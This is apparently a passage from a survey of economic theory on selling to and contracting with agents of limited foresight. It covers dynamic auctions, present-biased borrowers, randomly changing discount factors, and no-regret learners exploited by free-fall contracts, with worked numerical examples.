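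A buyer who always bids (1 − ε)μ keeps εμ per round on average. A buyer out of good standing could gain at most εμ/(2 − ε) per round, so any buyer who looks even one round ahead tries to stay in good standing. Over a long relationship, the seller gets at least (1 − ε)μ per round from such a buyer. A myopic buyer bids nothing, immediately loses its good standing, and then spends most of its time trying to buy at Myerson's price. The seller gets at least a fraction ε/2 of the revenue it could earn from that buyer by posting Myerson's price in every round.

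When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.2, the seller using this mechanism earns 0.4 per round from a forward-looking buyer but only 0.026 from a myopic one. A constant price of 0.5 earns 0.25 per round from either, so the mechanism is better only if the buyer is at least 60% likely to be forward-looking.

The guarantee is more useful when a few very high values account for much of the average. Suppose the buyer's value is at least p with probability 1/p, for every p from 1 to 1,000. Any fixed price in that range earns 1 per round, although the average value is 7.9. With ε = 0.2, the mechanism earns at least 6.3 from a forward-looking buyer and at least 0.1 from a myopic one.

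Agrawal and colleagues prove that if a buyer who bids nothing must pay nothing, the seller faces a trade-off between revenue from myopic buyers and revenue from forward-looking ones. For some distributions, a mechanism that guarantees a share ε of Myerson's revenue from myopic buyers cannot guarantee more than a share 1 − ε/2 of the average value from forward-looking ones. Their mechanism requires a buyer in good standing to pay for the good even in rounds when it is worth less than the bid. If the buyer must not lose money in any round, the seller's revenue from a buyer with limited foresight can be far below the average value.

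*Dynamic First Price Auctions Robust to Heterogeneous Buyers* (Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to many buyers with different levels of foresight. The seller sets each buyer's minimum bid based on that buyer's record, and temporarily excludes buyers who have won often recently so that others get a turn. Without knowing the mix of foresight levels, the seller earns a constant fraction of an upper bound on what it could earn from these buyers.

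### Present bias

The agents so far may have unknown foresight, but they do not regret their plans. A present-biased agent does. The standard model adds a second number, β, between 0 and 1. In period t, the agent values a stream of consumption c as

u(c_t) + β[δu(c_{t+1}) + δ²u(c_{t+2}) + …].

The factor β lowers the weight on everything after the present, while δ is the discount factor between consecutive future periods. If β = 0.8 and δ = 1, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 88 today. But β cancels out when the agent compares two future payments, so the agent's choice between them can reverse when the earlier one becomes immediate.

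A naive agent does not foresee these reversals because it overestimates how patient it will be in future, whereas an aware agent predicts its own behaviour correctly. Hernández and Possamaï (2023), in *Time-inconsistent contract theory*, trace this distinction to Robert Strotz, who also described a "pre-committed" agent that never revises its original plan.

A firm can profit from the naive agent's mistake. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, give an example with three periods and no interest. The agent has a total income of 1, a utility of √c in each period, β = ½ and δ = 1. If it had to fix a plan in period one, it would consume 2/3 immediately and 1/6 in each later period. The firm instead takes the income and provides 8/27 in period one, followed by a choice in period two:

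- the baseline option provides nothing in period two and 50/27 in period three;
- the alternative provides 8/27 in period two and 7/81 in period three.

In period one, the agent expects to choose the baseline, which makes the contract exactly as attractive as its own plan. In period two, the agent finds the alternative slightly better and chooses it, so the firm never has to provide the 50/27 and keeps 0.32 of the agent's income. If the same plan were the outside option of an agent with no present bias, the firm could keep at most 0.11. It could keep nothing from an aware agent, who already considers the plan the best use of its income.

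If firms compete, the agent gets this profit back as extra consumption. In every period of a longer contract, the agent expects to accept a sharp cut later, but when the time comes, it postpones the cut by another period. It can no longer do this in the last period. Its consumption is therefore the same as that of someone without present bias who gives too little weight to the last period alone.

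Gottlieb and Zhang judge welfare by the agent's long-run preferences, which leave out β. By this measure, an unaware agent's loss approaches zero as the contract gets longer, because the last period matters less and less. An aware agent's loss does not, because the agent commits to a plan with too much consumption in the first period. The table shows both losses when β = ½, δ = 0.9, utility is √c, income is 1 per period and the interest rate makes steady consumption ideal.

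| Periods | Best possible welfare | Naive agent's loss | Aware agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.093 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 0.048 | 0.297 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 0.001 | 0.352 |

In a *Corrigendum*, Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) confirm that this result holds whenever an equilibrium exists. An equilibrium may not exist if the agent's utility has an upper limit, because firms may then be unable to promise enough future utility to attract the agent.

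When a single firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the outcome also becomes efficient as the contract lengthens, but the naive agent ends up worse off than if it had refused. The firm earns more than it would from an agent without present bias. A profit-seeking principal who knows β can therefore earn the most from a naive agent.

The firm needs to know β but not how naive the agent is, because the same contract works for every degree of naivety. If the firm doesn't know β, a less biased agent could take a contract meant for a more biased one and actually choose the expensive baseline. To prevent this, firms give the more biased agents contracts with too little saving, and the resulting loss remains however long the contract lasts. The loss also remains if the agent can deal with several firms at once, because it could then borrow from one firm to get through the lean periods in another's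 baseline.

Contracts for work have the opposite effect from contracts for consumption. The baseline now requires the agent to finish the whole task in the next period, but in each period the agent postpones part of the work again. It therefore behaves as if its discount factor were βδ throughout. Suppose β = ½, δ = 1, the task lasts ten periods and the cost of effort is proportional to its square. The agent doubles its effort every period and leaves half the work for the last one. The total cost is 3.3 times the cost of spreading the work evenly.

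The problem changes again when the agent foresees its own reversals. In *Renegotiation and Dynamic Inconsistency*, Cetemen, Feng and Urgun (2022) study hidden effort when both the principal and the agent have this foresight and can renegotiate. They find that the agent's inconsistency matters much less than the principal's, because the principal has to motivate only the agent's present self, not its future selves. The agent's inconsistency may still complicate the best contract. Hernández and Possamaï adapt a well-known model in which the best payment is a fixed sum plus a share of the final output. This contract remains the best in one version with an aware, inconsistent agent, but not in another.

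### A discount factor that changes at random

People who reverse their choices may not be present-biased. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) propose an agent whose discount factor changes at random from period to period. Suppose it is 0.4 three-quarters of the time and 0.9 otherwise, which averages 0.525. If the agent can have a utility of 50 now or 100 next period, it usually takes the 50, because at a discount factor of 0.4 the 100 is worth only 40. If both dates are further away, the agent applies the average discount factor and prefers the later reward, which is worth 52.5 against 50. Yet this agent follows through on its plans, which already allow for impatient periods.

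Chatterjee and Garrett study this agent in a credit market much like Gottlieb and Zhang's. In one version, the agent thinks it may become patient but is always impatient. Firms again offer an option with very late consumption and another with earlier consumption on worse terms. The agent expects to choose the late option sometimes but always chooses the earlier one.

The contracts are similar, but Chatterjee and Garrett conclude that the agent consumes too late. Suppose the agent's discount factor is always 0.4, but the agent thinks 0.4 and 0.9 are equally likely. Until just before the end, competing firms give it the consumption path of someone with a discount factor of 0.65. With a utility of √c and no interest, consumption then falls by 58% each period, whereas an agent with a discount factor of 0.4 would be better off if it fell by 84%. The two papers disagree mainly about how to measure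 welfare. Gottlieb and Zhang would treat the impatience as a temptation and leave it out of the calculation, whereas Chatterjee and Garrett count it as the agent's true preference.

Consumption can be too late even when the agent predicts its patience correctly. Firms want to offer good terms to an agent who becomes patient, but an impatient agent would then claim to be patient too. Delaying the consumption under those terms makes the lie less attractive. Impatient agents can also be penalized with a less valuable package. In a three-period example where the discount factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, the remaining package is worth 3.10 at the market interest rate for an agent who turns out to be impatient and 3.57 for a patient one. With many possible discount factors, this penalty can grow gradually as patience falls.

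A regulator can't improve on these contracts when the agent's beliefs are correct. Competition already gives the agent the best terms that let firms break even and keep the agent honest, and a regulator would have to meet the same two conditions.

### Agents who learn from past payoffs

Some agents try different actions and mostly repeat whichever has done best so far, without planning ahead. A "mean-based" learner almost never chooses an action whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another's. Many standard learning algorithms are mean-based and also no-regret, where regret is measured against the offers the learner actually faced.

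In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) show that a seller can take almost all the value a no-regret learner gets from the goods. They cite evidence that most bidders in Bing's advertising auctions behave much like no-regret learners. Suppose, for example, that the good is always worth 0.5 to the buyer. For 50 rounds, the seller gives it free to anyone who bids 1, so the total payoff from bidding 1 rises to 25. For the next 50 rounds, the seller charges the full 1. The buyer loses 0.5 each round but keeps bidding 1, because that bid still has the highest total payoff until the last round, when the total falls to zero. By then the buyer has paid 50 for goods worth 50.

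A seller who knew that value could charge 0.5 each time. The method is useful when the buyer's value changes and only the buyer knows it. Braverman and colleagues switch from free to expensive at different times for different bids, so the seller gets nearly the full average value for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several such buyers.

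The buyer can protect itself with a different learning rule. Braverman and colleagues construct one against which the seller can do no better than post Myerson's price in every round. In Agrawal and colleagues' first mechanism, learners who judge bids only by the offers they have already faced generate revenue much as myopic buyers do, while those who also consider how the seller would have responded to a different strategy generate revenue much as forward-looking buyers do.

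A principal who employs a learning agent can exploit it by stopping its pay. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) considers a project worth 1 if it succeeds. The agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1/6 and succeed half the time, or work hard at a cost of 1/2 and always succeed. The principal pays only for success. Two constant contracts tie for best, one paying 1/3, which gets moderate effort, and the other paying 2/3, which gets hard work. Both leave the principal with 1/3 per round on average.

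Now suppose the relationship lasts 120 rounds, and the principal pays just over 2/3 for each success in the first 60 and nothing afterwards. The agent works hard in the first half and gains about 10 in total. A myopic agent, or a patient one who knew the plan, would stop working as soon as the pay stopped. The learner instead drops to moderate effort, because that still has a better record than doing nothing. It loses 1/6 per round until its gains are gone. The principal gets 60 × 1/3 + 60 × 1/2 = 50, compared with 40 from the best constant contract.

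Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that when a project can only succeed or fail, some contract of this form is the best the principal can offer a mean-based learner.

This agent ends with almost nothing, like the buyer in the auction, but a free-fall contract can also leave both sides better off. Suppose success is worth 4 to the principal and the agent has these options:

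| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 25% | 0.1 |
| Moderate | 50% | 0.7 |
| Hard | 100% | 2.3 |

The best constant contract pays 10% of the value of each success. The agent makes a light effort, and the principal gets 0.9 per round while the agent gets nothing. The best free-fall contract pays slightly over 80% for the first three-quarters of the relationship, then nothing. The agent works hard at first and makes a moderate effort after the pay stops. On average, the principal gets 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.1 per round and the agent gets 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.5.

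The principal could stop paying earlier and take back more of the agent's gains, but the agent would then switch to light effort, which is worth only 1 per round. In an auction, the seller can take back the buyer's gains directly by charging more than the good is worth. An employer in this model can't charge the agent, so it can only benefit from unpaid work, which becomes less valuable as the agent's effort falls.

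A more careful learning rule, no-swap-regret, would protect the agent from free-fall contracts. The principal could then do no better than the best constant contract, and in this example the agent would lose its 0.5.

The principal also has to know when the relationship will end. If the relationship in the last example had ended just before the pay stopped, the principal would have earned only 0.8 per round, less than from the constant contract. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage the principal can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens.
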